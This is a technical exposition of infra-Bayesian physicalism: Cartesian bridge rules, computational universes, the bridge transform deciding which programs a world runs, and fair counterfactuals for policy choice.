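An infra-Bayesian agent can leave parts of the world undescribed, but its hypotheses are still about its own actions and observations, so it is still a Cartesian agent. Researchers at MIRI named the problem of doing without this boundary between agent and world naturalized induction. The LessWrong reference page *Naturalized induction* describes the goal as a method of learning from data in which the reasoner treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argued that Solomonoff induction, on which AIXI relies, is a poor foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable.

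### The cost of bridge rules

A physical theory describes particles or fields, while a camera outputs pixel values. To predict the pixels, a Cartesian agent has to add bridge rules that locate the camera in the universe and translate the state of the surrounding matter into pixels. It needs similar rules to translate its action signals into physical effects.

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, shows how making these rules simpler can make the physics more complicated. Cai, an imaginary agent, sees four patches of colour at a time. It assumes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that each patch shows one neighbouring tile. Under one hypothesis, the same colour code applies in all four directions, but the physics is complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and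 a grey one turns black, and black tiles follow further rules. Under the other hypothesis, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes, but a grey tile to the north looks black to Cai. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours next.

Bridge rules have to count towards a hypothesis's complexity, because otherwise an agent could defend absurd physics, such as a universe that consists of one apricot whose atoms are each linked to some complex experience. For a real agent, Kosoy and Appel think the rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. This undermines the reason for preferring simple hypotheses. A simplicity prior gives a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis that takes n bits to write, because the world seems to follow simple laws, but a Cartesian agent's hypothesis also includes long bridge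 rules that look arbitrary.

One can reply that the appendix takes little data to learn. Suppose the bridge rules take a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Whenever the true hypothesis correctly predicts a bit that a rival treats as a coin flip, its weight relative to that rival doubles, so 8,000 such bits cancel the penalty for the appendix's length. A camera can deliver that many bits quickly.

Kosoy and Appel answer that this holds for Solomonoff induction, but that practical learners can need far more data as descriptions get longer. Their example is a game in which the agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. If the password has 10 binary digits, trying every possibility takes about 500 attempts on average. With 20 digits, the description is only 10 bits longer, but the search takes about 500,000 attempts. So a short description can take very long to learn, but bridge rules may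 not be like passwords, since a wrong password reveals almost nothing, while every image carries some information about the camera.

Their other answer is about what happens after the agent has narrowed its hypotheses to a few that all predict well. These rarely disagree, so the data that could separate them arrives slowly, and one wrong prediction may matter a lot. A penalty of 500 bits on the true hypothesis multiplies a rival's relative weight by 2⁵⁰⁰, and the rival could be a simulation that someone designed to mislead the agent. The prior also gives the agent no information about what kind of object it is. Linking its observations to a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as linking them to a robot, so the agent initially finds the two about equally plausible.

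### The towel over the camera

Someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and all the pixels go black. Ordinary physics explains the agent's past observations, but so does ordinary physics with the exception that the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes as soon as all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss the exception, but for a Cartesian agent "all the pixels are black" is a very short description. If the exception adds 20 bits, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. If the agent had to write the exception in terms of particles, it would need to pick out one camera from all the matter in the universe, which could take thousands of bits.

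The reply that bridge rules are easy to learn does not help here. The two hypotheses agree about everything that happens before the towel falls, so earlier data can't change their relative weights. The agent would learn from a single towel that black pixels are harmless, but not that all-red ones are. Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be highly uncertain about what follows any event that is simple to describe in terms of their own observations. They don't calculate how uncertain, and a millionth is not much. The total uncertainty depends on how many such exceptions there are and how few bits each one takes to describe.

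### Theories of the agent's own origin

By Bayes' rule, a fact favours one theory over another to the extent that the first theory makes it more probable, so the theory of evolution gains some support from explaining why humans exist. People then use the theory for other purposes, such as predicting that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria.

A Cartesian agent, unlike a human, cannot use its own existence as evidence for one hypothesis over another. All its hypotheses are about what it will observe, so they all assume that it exists, and its existence has probability 1 under each of them. Kosoy told Filan that for such an agent, events before it existed are undefined. This may matter little in practice, because the agent could still learn about resistant bacteria from observations such as fossils and laboratory results.

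### Computational universes

Kosoy and Appel write hypotheses from no particular point of view, and the agent looks for its own program in the world each hypothesis describes. If that world runs the program on a certain input, the agent can expect to observe that input. A hypothesis therefore has to cover the outputs of programs as well as physics.

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe y assigns one output from Σ to each program in R, and Γ = Σᴿ is the set of all such assignments. With ten programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 elements.

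For an example with two programs, let r₁ return 1 if 2,047 is prime and 0 if it is not, and let r₂ do the same for 8,191. There are four computational universes:

| Computational universe | Output of r₁ (is 2,047 prime?) | Output of r₂ (is 8,191 prime?) |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y₃ | 1 | 0 |
| y₄ | 1 | 1 |

The true one is y₂, since 8,191 is prime and 2,047 = 23 × 89. An agent that has not done the division can consider all four. Γ has no axioms or rules of inference, so a false output does not imply everything, whereas a false statement of arithmetic does in classical logic. In y₄, r₁ outputs 1, and this implies nothing about 23 × 89.

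Suppose R also contained a program r₃ that returns 1 if 23 × 89 = 2,047. Some computational universes would then give both r₁ and r₃ the output 1, which is arithmetically impossible. Including these universes in Γ does no harm. An agent that knows how the two programs are related can give them no weight.

R must also include the agent's own program G, with a separate entry G(h) for every history h of actions and observations. In the five-and-ten problem, G returns 5 in some computational universes and 10 in others. G actually returns only one of these, but the agent can consider both without proving anything false.

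### Adding physics

A physicalist hypothesis consists of its own finite set Φ of physical states and an ultracontribution Θ on the pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a state in Φ. Θ is therefore a single joint belief about mathematics and physics. A physical state can be a complete history of the universe, such as everything that happens on a grid of cells over a thousand time steps. At least one contribution in Θ must have a total of exactly 1.

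Suppose a computer runs r₁ and displays the result, and let Φ contain two states, "the screen shows 0" and "the screen shows 1". Pairing each state with each of the four computational universes gives eight pairs. If the computer works, only four are possible: y₁ and y₂ with a 0 on the screen, and y₃ and y₄ with a 1. If an agent knows nothing else, its Θ is the set of all contributions that give weight only to these four pairs.

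The agent can now ask what would happen if r₁ returned 1. It keeps only the contributions in Θ that give no weight to y₁ and y₂. All the remaining weight is on pairs in which the screen shows 1, so the agent concludes that the screen would show 1, without assuming that 2,047 is prime. This works because the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output of r₁. If its belief were a single probability distribution that gave y₂ probability 1, no weight would be left, and the agent would face the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem. Seeing a 0 on the screen does not remove the uncertainty from Θ, because the agent chooses a policy in advance for all possible histories and does not revise Θ as it makes observations.

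A hypothesis could also allow all eight pairs, and then the agent would learn nothing about r₁ from the screen. Kosoy told Filan that beliefs about physics and programs have to be linked "because otherwise it's just not going to work". An operation called the bridge transform uses these links to derive which programs the world runs.

#### Why each hypothesis has its own Φ

The agent's prior gives a weight ζ(i) to each hypothesis Θᵢ, and each hypothesis can have its own Φᵢ. One may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, another in terms of atoms, and a third in terms of quantum fields. A fixed Φ would commit the agent to one of these vocabularies before it had learned anything, and would require bridge rules to translate the others into it.

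The agent cannot average these hypotheses directly, because a tennis ball and a quantum field are not values of the same variable. But all the hypotheses share Γ, so the agent can work out which programs the world would run under each one, discard the physical states, and take the average.

The agent discards the physical states Φ in the end, but Kosoy says they matter for the choice of prior, because descriptions of physics are what one expects to be simple. She has allowed that a prior defined directly on facts about programs might work about as well. She and Appel did not define a simplicity prior in 2021. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could adapt Solomonoff's construction by replacing his Turing machines with machines that can consult an outside source, or oracle. The agent would have Knightian uncertainty about the oracle's answers.

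#### What happens to the earlier problems

Physicalist hypotheses contain no bridge rules, so they incur no penalty for them. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* had doubted that any agent could do without some step from its internal data to physics. Kosoy and Appel keep such a step, a search for the agent's program, but it is the same under every hypothesis and so makes none of them longer. This requires the agent to know its own source code. They expect physicalist agents to learn faster because they avoid the penalty, but they have not proved it.

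A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when the camera goes black now needs a long description, since a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics. The hypothesis could instead tie the change to the agent's program receiving black pixels as input, but it would then have to include that program. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about as much complexity as the agent's own source code has. An agent with very short code would therefore have less protection against such hypotheses.

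The agent's existence is also no longer guaranteed. Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of 0.5, and the world runs the agent's program with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.001 under the second. The agent's choice usually makes no difference in a world that does not run its program. If the choice matters equally wherever the program does run, the first hypothesis has an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on the decision and the second has 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The agent therefore acts as if the first were 800 times as likely, so a theory like evolution gets the credit it should for making the agent's existence more probable.

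A Cartesian agent might also arrive at physicalism by itself, since Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis. But a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so the hypothesis would be infinitely long. An agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its program might get around this. Kosoy told Filan that she was still a little confused about this, but thought it would still be an advantage to start as a physicalist. Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one also requires the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little initial weight to the idea that it is separate from the world.

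### Programs that never halt

Some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. For example, a program that searches for an even prime greater than 2, and stops only when it finds one, will never return anything. Every computational universe still assigns it an output. This initially worried Kosoy and Appel, but they decided that it does not matter. No physical event will ever show an output from the program, so nothing can contradict the invented one. One can read each entry in y as the claim that if the program halts, it returns that output.

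### The agent's computer

The agent also has a computer on which it can run the programs in R, an arrangement Kosoy had earlier proposed as Turing reinforcement learning. The theory connects the computer with Γ through a relation C between computational universes and destinies. A destiny is a complete sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed time limit. Suppose one action makes the computer run r₁, and the next observation is the result. A destiny in which the agent takes this action and sees 0 is consistent with y₁ and y₂, but not with y₃ or y₄. The relation assumes that the computer gives correct results, but it does not depend on how the computer works.

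With a computer, the agent can learn about programs by experiment. Suppose it finds from a few observations that part of its environment behaves like a short program that runs too slowly to give answers in time. A longer, faster program may have the same outputs, but the agent would need a great many observations to discover it from the environment alone. It can instead compare the two programs on its computer when it has nothing urgent to do, and then use the fast one. Kosoy expected such an agent to learn to do this, but had not worked out the details when she proposed the idea.

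### Logical uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the Cartesian agent with a video-game player. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold each game in his head, so he knows everything that follows from its rules. The physicalist agent can be uncertain about both the world and the outputs of programs it has not run. Its uncertainty about programs is a form of logical uncertainty, since mathematics determines a program's outputs.

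The theory does not explain how strongly the agent should believe a particular mathematical claim. Consider a program that returns 1 if the trillionth decimal digit of π is even. Most people who have not looked up the digit would put the chance of a 1 at about one half. Total uncertainty over Γ gives no such probability, and an agent with that belief would refuse an even bet on either answer. A hypothesis that assigns probability one half is allowed, but it has to come from the prior. Logical induction assigns such probabilities, but to sentences, which Γ does not contain. The closest equivalent here to an unproved theorem is a program that searches for a proof of it up to a certain length.

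Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to the understanding of logical uncertainty itself. It takes the account of logical uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism and the computer already provide, and applies it to the agent's place in the world. MIRI's researchers had also treated logical uncertainty and the agent's place in the world as separate problems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, has separate sections on realistic world-models and logical uncertainty.

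It is debatable how much the theory loses by not covering unproved theorems. In an exchange with Kosoy about learning and logic, Demski wanted a theory of how people estimate the probability that an unproved statement of arithmetic is true, which they seem to do quite well. Kosoy was not convinced that reasoning with formal logic helps an agent achieve its goals. Any agent can run a program only for a limited time, and she thought that a simpler approach without logic would do whatever logic could feasibly do. If she is right, the theory loses little, but it then depends on the prior whenever the agent has to bet on the result of a calculation it cannot finish.

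## The bridge transform: which computations a universe runs

In the example of the two prime-testing programs, the screen changes with the output of r₁ but not with the output of r₂. This fits Kosoy's explanation to Filan that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on what the program returned. The bridge transform makes this idea precise.

The agent can use the same test to find itself. Suppose its program G, given the input "red room", returns either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If a hypothesis implies that the physical world would differ depending on which G returned, then that world runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs its own source code for this test, and it can always obtain it by a standard technique called quining.

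### The definition

The bridge transform attaches a set α of computational universes to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x. This set, called the manifest facts, contains the universes that x does not distinguish. If every universe in α assigns a program the same output, the world runs that program.

Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of all pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. By their Definition 1.1, a contribution θ on triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

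1. Support: supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ.
2. Remapping: for every map s from Γ to Γ, pr_{Γ×Φ} [ χ_{elΓ×Φ} · (s × id)∗ θ ] ∈ Θ.

Here supp θ is the set of triples to which θ gives some weight. The support condition requires y to be a member of α, because the physical state cannot rule out the computational universe it occurs with.

The formula in the remapping condition describes four steps, from right to left.

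- Choose a map s, which assigns to each computational universe another one or the same one. Move the weight of every triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), leaving α and x as they were.
- Delete the weight of every triple in which s(y) is not a member of α.
- Drop α, and add up the weights of triples that have the same y and x.
- Check that the result is one of the contributions in Θ.

Intuitively, if x does not distinguish the members of α, replacing y with any other member should still give a situation that the hypothesis allows. The check has to succeed for every map. With four computational universes there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. Ten programs that each return 0 or 1 give 1,024 computational universes, and so 1,024 to the power of 1,024 maps, which is too many to check one at a time.

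In the screen example, Θ allows four pairs: y₁ and y₂ with a 0 on the screen, and y₃ and y₄ with a 1. Suppose the screen shows 0 and the computational universe is y₂, in which r₁ returns 0 and r₂ returns 1.

- Try α = {y₁, y₂}. A map that sends y₂ to y₁ gives the pair of y₁ and a 0 on the screen, which Θ allows. A map that sends y₂ to y₃ or y₄ leads outside α, so the weight disappears, and the empty contribution belongs to every ultracontribution. The triple passes.
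- Try α = {y₁, y₂, y₃}. A map that sends y₂ to y₃ now stays within α. It gives a world in which r₁ returns 1 and the screen shows 0, which Θ excludes. The triple fails.

The largest possible α is therefore {y₁, y₂}. The program r₁ returns 0 under both y₁ and y₂, while the output of r₂ differs between them. So the world runs r₁, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think that it runs r₂.

The transform does not change the agent's beliefs about physics and outputs. Dropping α from every member of Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. The result lies within Θ because the identity map is one of the maps s. Every member of Θ is also recovered, because one can always set α = {y}, and any map that changes y then deletes the weight.

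### A screen that is sometimes wrong

So far the screen either depends on r₁ completely or not at all. Suppose now that r₁ is the only program and that the screen is unreliable:

| Output of r₁ | Screen shows 0 | Screen shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent has total uncertainty about the output, so Θ contains both rows, every mixture of them, and every smaller contribution. The world does not run r₁ if α = {0, 1}. We want to know how much weight a member of the bridge transform can put on that case.

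The map that sends both outputs to 1 keeps all the weight for which α = {0, 1} and the screen shows 0, and pairs it with output 1. Θ never gives more than 0.2 to a world in which r₁ returns 1 and the screen shows 0, so this weight is at most 0.2. By the same argument with the map that sends both outputs to 0, the weight for which α = {0, 1} and the screen shows 1 is at most 0.3. Together they come to at most 0.5.

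A contribution can reach this limit. Let r₁ return 0, and divide the top row of the table as follows:

- weight 0.5 on a screen that shows 0, with α = {0};
- weight 0.2 on a screen that shows 0, with α = {0, 1};
- weight 0.3 on a screen that shows 1, with α = {0, 1}.

Dropping α recovers the top row, 0.7 and 0.3. A map that sends 0 to 1 deletes the 0.5 and leaves 0.2 and 0.3 paired with output 1. Neither number exceeds the matching one in the bottom row, so the result is in Θ.

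The general rule uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here it is

d = ½ (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5.

Proposition 2.6 of the 2021 post states that, for a program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that the world does not run it is 1 − d. If the two outputs never lead to the same physical state, d is 1 and the world certainly runs the program. If both lead to the same distribution over physical states, d is 0 and the probability that the world does not run the program can be as high as 1.

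The table also fits a process that begins with a fair coin flip. On heads, the screen shows 0 with probability 0.4, regardless of r₁. On tails, it shows the output of r₁. The chance of a 0 on the screen is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 if r₁ returns 0, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it returns 1, as in the table. The companion post *Infra Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that the distance d, here 0.5, is the smallest probability of tails that can produce the table.

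### Why one distribution is not enough

This calculation depended heavily on the agent's Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose instead that the agent gives each output of r₁ a probability of one half, and that the screen always stays blank. A contribution that puts its whole weight of 1 on α = {0, 1} then fails, although one would expect this world not to run r₁. For this contribution, the map that sends both outputs to 0 gives a weight of 1 to "r₁ returns 0 and the screen is blank", but the agent's single distribution gives that pair only 0.5.

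The same thing happens whenever Θ comes from a single distribution. Suppose a member of the transform has a total weight of 1 and puts some of it on a triple whose α contains both y and another universe y′. Before any remapping, the pair (y′, x) already has all the weight the distribution gives it. A map that sends y to y′ and changes nothing else adds more weight to this pair, so the result is no longer in Θ. So α can contain only y, and the world runs every program. In the blank-screen example, a contribution can include the case "not run" only if it has less weight elsewhere, and that case gets at most 0.5.

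With total uncertainty about the output, Θ contains a weight of 1 on either output, and the case "not run" passes with its full weight. So the result depends on whether the agent assigns an output a probability of one half or no probability at all, which makes the theory's treatment of logical uncertainty more awkward. If a hypothesis gives probability one half to the trillionth digit of π being even, it implies, apart from the missing weight, that every world runs the program that computes the digit, including worlds where nobody has tried to compute it.

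### Running part of a program

α can also record a fact about programs without fixing the output of any of them. Suppose a lamp is on when r₁ and r₂ return the same output and off when they differ. If the lamp is off, the largest α is {y₂, y₃}. In y₂ the outputs are 0 and 1, and in y₃ they are 1 and 0, so neither program has a fixed output. The world runs neither r₁ nor r₂, but the fact that they differ is manifest. If a screen also shows the output of r₁, α shrinks to {y₂}, and the world runs both.

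A universe can also run a program only partly. If a program returns a digit from 0 to 9 and the physical world depends only on whether the digit is even, α still contains five possible outputs.

"Run" is therefore a loose word for what the transform detects. A printed table of primes contains the output of r₂, and a different output would have led to a different table. Under a hypothesis that includes this link, the world runs r₂ even if Φ describes only the printed page. The transform does not detect the steps of the calculation unless they are included as separate programs, such as one that returns the contents of the computer's memory after a thousand steps.

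### More detail can only add programs

The agent can be certain that a world runs a program, but never that it does not. If a contribution belongs to the bridge transform, replacing any α in it with a smaller set that still contains y gives another contribution in the transform. This is because the remapping step deletes more weight when α is smaller, and Θ contains every contribution that is smaller than one of its members. For the unreliable screen, the highest probability of "not run" is 0.5, while the highest probability of "run" is 1.

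The same thing happens when Szűcs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to quantum mechanics. The highest probability that the universe contains a copy of the agent with a given history is always 1, so it can't be used to compare histories. Szűcs therefore uses the highest probability that the universe contains no such copy.

Kosoy and Appel accept this limit because any physical description may leave something out. Suppose the computer that runs r₁ also has a light on the back showing the output of r₂. A description that covers only the screen gives {y₁, y₂} as the largest α, and one that also covers the light gives {y₂}. If the transform had concluded from the screen alone that r₂ does not run, the more detailed description would contradict it. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that this could happen at any level, since even quantum fields might be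 a coarse description of something finer that runs more programs.

A refinement replaces a physical description with a more detailed one. Kosoy and Appel proved that applying the transform to the detailed description and then discarding the added detail gives a belief at least as informative as the one from the coarse description. So refinement can add programs but never remove them. The belief about programs stays exactly the same if the added detail is either a second screen that copies the first or the result of an unrelated coin toss.

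Learning has an effect similar to looking more closely. If the agent starts by allowing all eight pairs of a computational universe and a screen reading, α can be all of Γ. Once it narrows the hypothesis to the four pairs that fit a working computer, α can be no larger than {y₁, y₂} or {y₃, y₄}, and the world runs r₁.

One consequence is the monotonicity principle, because an agent that assumes the worst cannot usefully want a program not to run if it can never rule out that the program runs. The conservative bridge transform, a 2025 revision, avoids this restriction by starting only from the largest sets α that the original transform allows.

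The transform is also idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time adds nothing. In the screen example, if we discard the screen and use the sets α as the physical states, the largest α that goes with the state {y₁, y₂} is {y₁, y₂} again. So α keeps all the information in the physical state about the outputs of programs, which justifies discarding Φ before averaging over hypotheses.

For finite sets, the transform is also continuous, so a small change in Θ changes the result only a little. This fails when the physical states form a continuum. Suppose a pointer stands at exactly 0.5 if a program returns 0 and slightly to the right of 0.5 if it returns 1. The two positions are different states even if the gap is too small to measure, so the world certainly runs the program. That certainty disappears abruptly when the gap reaches zero.

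### Mixing two hypotheses can erase a program

Kosoy and Appel give an example with one program and one screen in which averaging two hypotheses loses information that both contain. Under Θ₁, the screen shows the program's output. Under Θ₂, the wires are crossed and the screen shows the opposite. In both cases the screen depends completely on the output, so the world runs the program.

An equal mixture of the two hypotheses gives the same probabilities whatever the program returns. The screen shows 0 or 1 with probability one half each, because the wires are equally likely to be straight or crossed. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 0, and the transform allows the world not to run the program. Cryptographers use this effect to hide a secret bit. They flip the bit or leave it alone according to a coin toss, and the result reveals nothing about the bit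 to anyone who did not see the coin.

If the physical states include the wiring, the universe again counts as running the program. There are then four states, such as "straight wires, screen shows 0", and none is possible under both outputs, so the world certainly runs the program. Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform of a mixture equals the mixture of the transforms whenever the hypotheses have no physical states in common. The agent's prior meets this condition because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states Φ, so averaging over the hypotheses doesn't remove any program from those that run.

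### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have long argued about when a physical object carries out a computation, partly because many think that a mind is a computation carried out by a brain. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. In 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar (Shagrir, *Computation Implementation Cognition*). If they were right, it would be pointless to ask which programs a world runs.

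*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) recounts Putnam's argument about machines that take no input and move through a finite number of states by fixed rules. One such machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 never repeats its exact physical state, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. If A stands for all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for those in the other minutes, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. One can match the rock to any other machine of this kind by grouping the rock's states differently.

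Chalmers objected that an object runs a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that never arose. With slightly different weather, the rock might have gone from an A state to one that is neither A nor B. The machine's rules may also cover states that it did not visit during those seven minutes, and nothing in Putnam's rock corresponds to those states.

But Chalmers then showed that very simple objects can meet these stricter requirements. An object needs only a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can match the clock's steps at dial setting 1 with the machine's run from one starting state. If that run misses some of the machine's states, we can match the clock's steps at dial setting 2 with a run from one of those, and so on until every state has a counterpart. The object then moves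 to the right next state from any clock reading and dial setting, so it carries out every computation of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), Chalmers therefore also requires that the separate components of the computation correspond to separate physical parts.

The bridge transform handles the clock and dial without this extra requirement. Let r be the program that returns the machine's state five steps after the starting state that goes with dial setting 2. After five steps, the clock shows its sixth state and the dial still points to 2, whatever r returns. The total variation distance is therefore 0, and the transform gives no reason to think the object runs r. Chalmers's requirements concern what would happen if the object had been in a different physical state, with the machine's rules held fixed, whereas the transform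 depends on what would happen if the program had returned something else. If r had returned something else, a philosopher would have to match the machine's states to the object's differently, but the clock and dial would be the same.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* gives a related answer. One can match the steps of any computation with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this matching only lists the steps. The post uses computational complexity theory to argue that some matchings do more than that. The bridge transform doesn't need a measure of how much a matching contributes to a computation, because its definition includes no matching between physical states and outputs.

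This answer still depends on how the hypothesis describes the physical world. Suppose it gives the rock two states, "the rock shows 0" and "the rock shows 1", and defines "shows" by whichever matching makes the rock agree with r. These states change with the output of r, so under this hypothesis the world runs r. Definition 1.1 does not exclude such a description. The agent has to rely on its simplicity prior, which penalizes the description for having to include r itself. This gives hardly any protection when r is very short.

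The philosophers ask whether a single object runs a program, whereas the transform determines whether a whole world does. If Φ consists of complete histories of the universe, the result shows that something in the universe depends on r, but not what. To find out whether a particular rock runs r, one has to restrict Φ to that rock's states. Even then, a rock next to a computer running r may end up very slightly warmer or cooler depending on the output, and in a sufficiently detailed physics the rock would then count as running r too.

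### Whether the answer depends on the agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, a rock that the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through 0101, like a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output becomes its next input. Let r be the program that computes the fourth value in this sequence. The rock warms up in the same way whatever r returns, so an agent with Knightian uncertainty about r has no reason to think that the rock runs r.

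But the fourth value is 1, and an agent that knows this gives no weight to computational universes in which r returns 0. Every α then contains only universes in which r returns 1, so the agent has to conclude that the rock runs r, and that an empty room does too. In general, if Θ gives weight only to universes in some set F, then every α is a subset of F, and every fact about programs that the agent is certain of is manifest everywhere.

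Two agents can therefore agree about all of physics and disagree about which programs the world runs. Suppose a slow program and a fast one always return the same output. An agent that knows this counts a world that runs the fast program as also running the slow one, while an agent that does not know it may count the world as running only the fast one.

Kosoy and Appel raised this problem themselves. Physicalism is supposed to give no observer a special role, but Θ looks like one agent's subjective knowledge. They reply that the agent is part of the physical world. If it has learned that F is true, its memory records F, so F is manifest in the state of the universe. A second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist must agree that F is manifest if the first has learned it. They took this only as a sign that there may be an objective fact after all, and suggested looking for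 a theorem about when physicalist agents must agree.

This reply works best for worlds that contain the agent. But F is also manifest under the agent's hypotheses about worlds that do not contain it, even though nothing in such a world has to record F. The reply also assumes that the agent has learned something true. If two agents are certain of opposite things about the same program, at least one of them is wrong, yet each will count the output it believes in as manifest. In a later comment on Szűcs's post, Kosoy says the transform gives the information about computations that a physical theory implies "from the perspective of the agent". This is a more modest claim than saying there is one correct list of the programs a universe runs.

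Szűcs points out that the answer also depends on which universes Γ includes. A realistic Γ would include many universes that contradict themselves, such as one in which the same digit of some quantity is both 7 and 3. He suggests keeping only a part of Γ that is consistent enough for a physical theory to make sense in every remaining universe. Kosoy and Appel proved that removing universes to which the hypothesis gives no weight does not change the result. But someone has to decide which universes to exclude in the first place, and the stricter that decision, the more programs every world runs. If only the true computational universe remained, every world would run every program.

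Szűcs also has doubts about the definition itself. The remapping condition uses every map from Γ to Γ, and he writes that this "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". A computational universe is a list of programs with their outputs, but a map from Γ to Γ can ignore that structure, for example by changing one program's output according to what an unrelated program returns. Kosoy and Appel do not claim to have derived the definition from a clear idea of what running a program is, and justify it mainly by its mathematical properties.

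For the unreliable screen, the limit of 0.5 on "not run" came only from the two maps that each send every universe to a single one, so any definition that keeps those maps and the map that changes nothing would give the same limit. Szűcs thinks his quantum mechanics results might also survive a change in the definition in some form, because they mostly need only that, for any two computational universes, some map takes one to the other.

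## How the agent compares its options

The bridge transform turns each hypothesis into a belief about which programs the world runs. To choose a policy, the agent also has to know what the world would run if the agent's own program, G, followed that policy. Γ already contains what the agent needs, because it includes computational universes in which G returns actions that G does not actually return. The agent groups the universes in Γ by what G does in them and compares the results.

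G takes a history h and returns the next action, and R contains the computation G(h) for every h. If there are more actions than output symbols, several programs together encode each action. For example, ten programs with outputs of 0 and 1 can encode any of 1,024 actions. G_y(h) is the action that G returns after h in the computational universe y.

Consider an agent that moves left or right, sees a light turn red or green, and then moves again. It has to decide after five possible histories: the empty one at the start, and the four combinations of first move and colour. If R contains only G's answers to these histories, Γ has 2⁵ = 32 elements, each a complete policy.

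### Copies with false memories

The obvious way to evaluate a policy π is to keep only the pairs (y, α) in which G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h. Kosoy and Appel call the resulting set C^π_naive. Evaluating policies this way matches how updateless decision theory compares them.

But anyone with the code can run G on a history that never happened. Suppose G goes left at the start, and someone runs it on the history (right, red). This copy remembers a move it never made. If that person causes the agent a loss of 1 unless the copy goes left, a naive agent will prefer policies that go left after (right, red).

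Kosoy and Appel think it unfair to hold the agent responsible for such copies, because a learner has to trust its own memory. If a record of what worked yesterday might be forged, and the agent has to do well in the forged cases too, nobody can prove that it learns anything. The agent also has to trust its computer's results. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory, likewise notes that guarantees about learning need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

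Definition 1.5 of the 2021 post therefore limits the histories on which G has to follow the policy. For a pair (y, α), the set H_yα contains a history h if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever h contains an action a after a shorter history g, every computational universe in α has G(g) = a.
2. At least one destiny that begins with h is consistent with y, according to the relation C that represents the agent's computer.

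The fair counterfactual, C^π_fair, is the set of all pairs (y, α) in which G_y(h) = π(h) for every h in H_yα.

Condition 1 requires that the world ran G at every earlier step and that G returned the action in the record. The prankster's history fails this condition because G goes left at the start in y, which is a member of α, so the universes in α do not all have G going right. Condition 2 concerns the computer. Suppose a history includes the result 1 for r₁, the program that tests whether 2,047 is prime. In a universe where r₁ returns 0, no consistent destiny begins with that history, so G does not have to follow the policy there.

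The conditions are slightly looser than "really lived through" suggests, because the last observation does not have to be correct unless it comes from the computer. If G went left and the light turned red, H_yα still contains (left, green). A simulation therefore counts even if it shows the agent a false colour after a correct first move, which matters when a predictor simulates the agent.

The fair definition can also raise the agent's loss. The agent treats G's answer to the prankster as something it does not control and, if the hypothesis leaves that answer open, assumes the worst. Every policy that starts with a move to the left then gets a loss of 1, which the agent could avoid under the naive definition. In general, no policy ever gets a lower loss under the fair definition, because C^π_fair contains every pair in C^π_naive and so its worst case is at least as bad.

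Kosoy and Appel call Definition 1.5 tentative. They had one result in its favour, that C^π_fair depends only on what π does after histories that π itself can produce. If h is in H_yα, then G returned each earlier action in h, and since G follows π on those earlier steps too, π prescribes the same actions. In the example with the light, a policy that starts on the left needs to specify actions only after (left, red) and (left, green), so only 8 of the 32 policies need to be compared.

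In later notes on learning, Kosoy went further and had the agent ignore the side effects of its own computing. She accepted that this departs from updateless choice, but defended it with Yudkowsky's idea that a decision problem is fair if it depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides.

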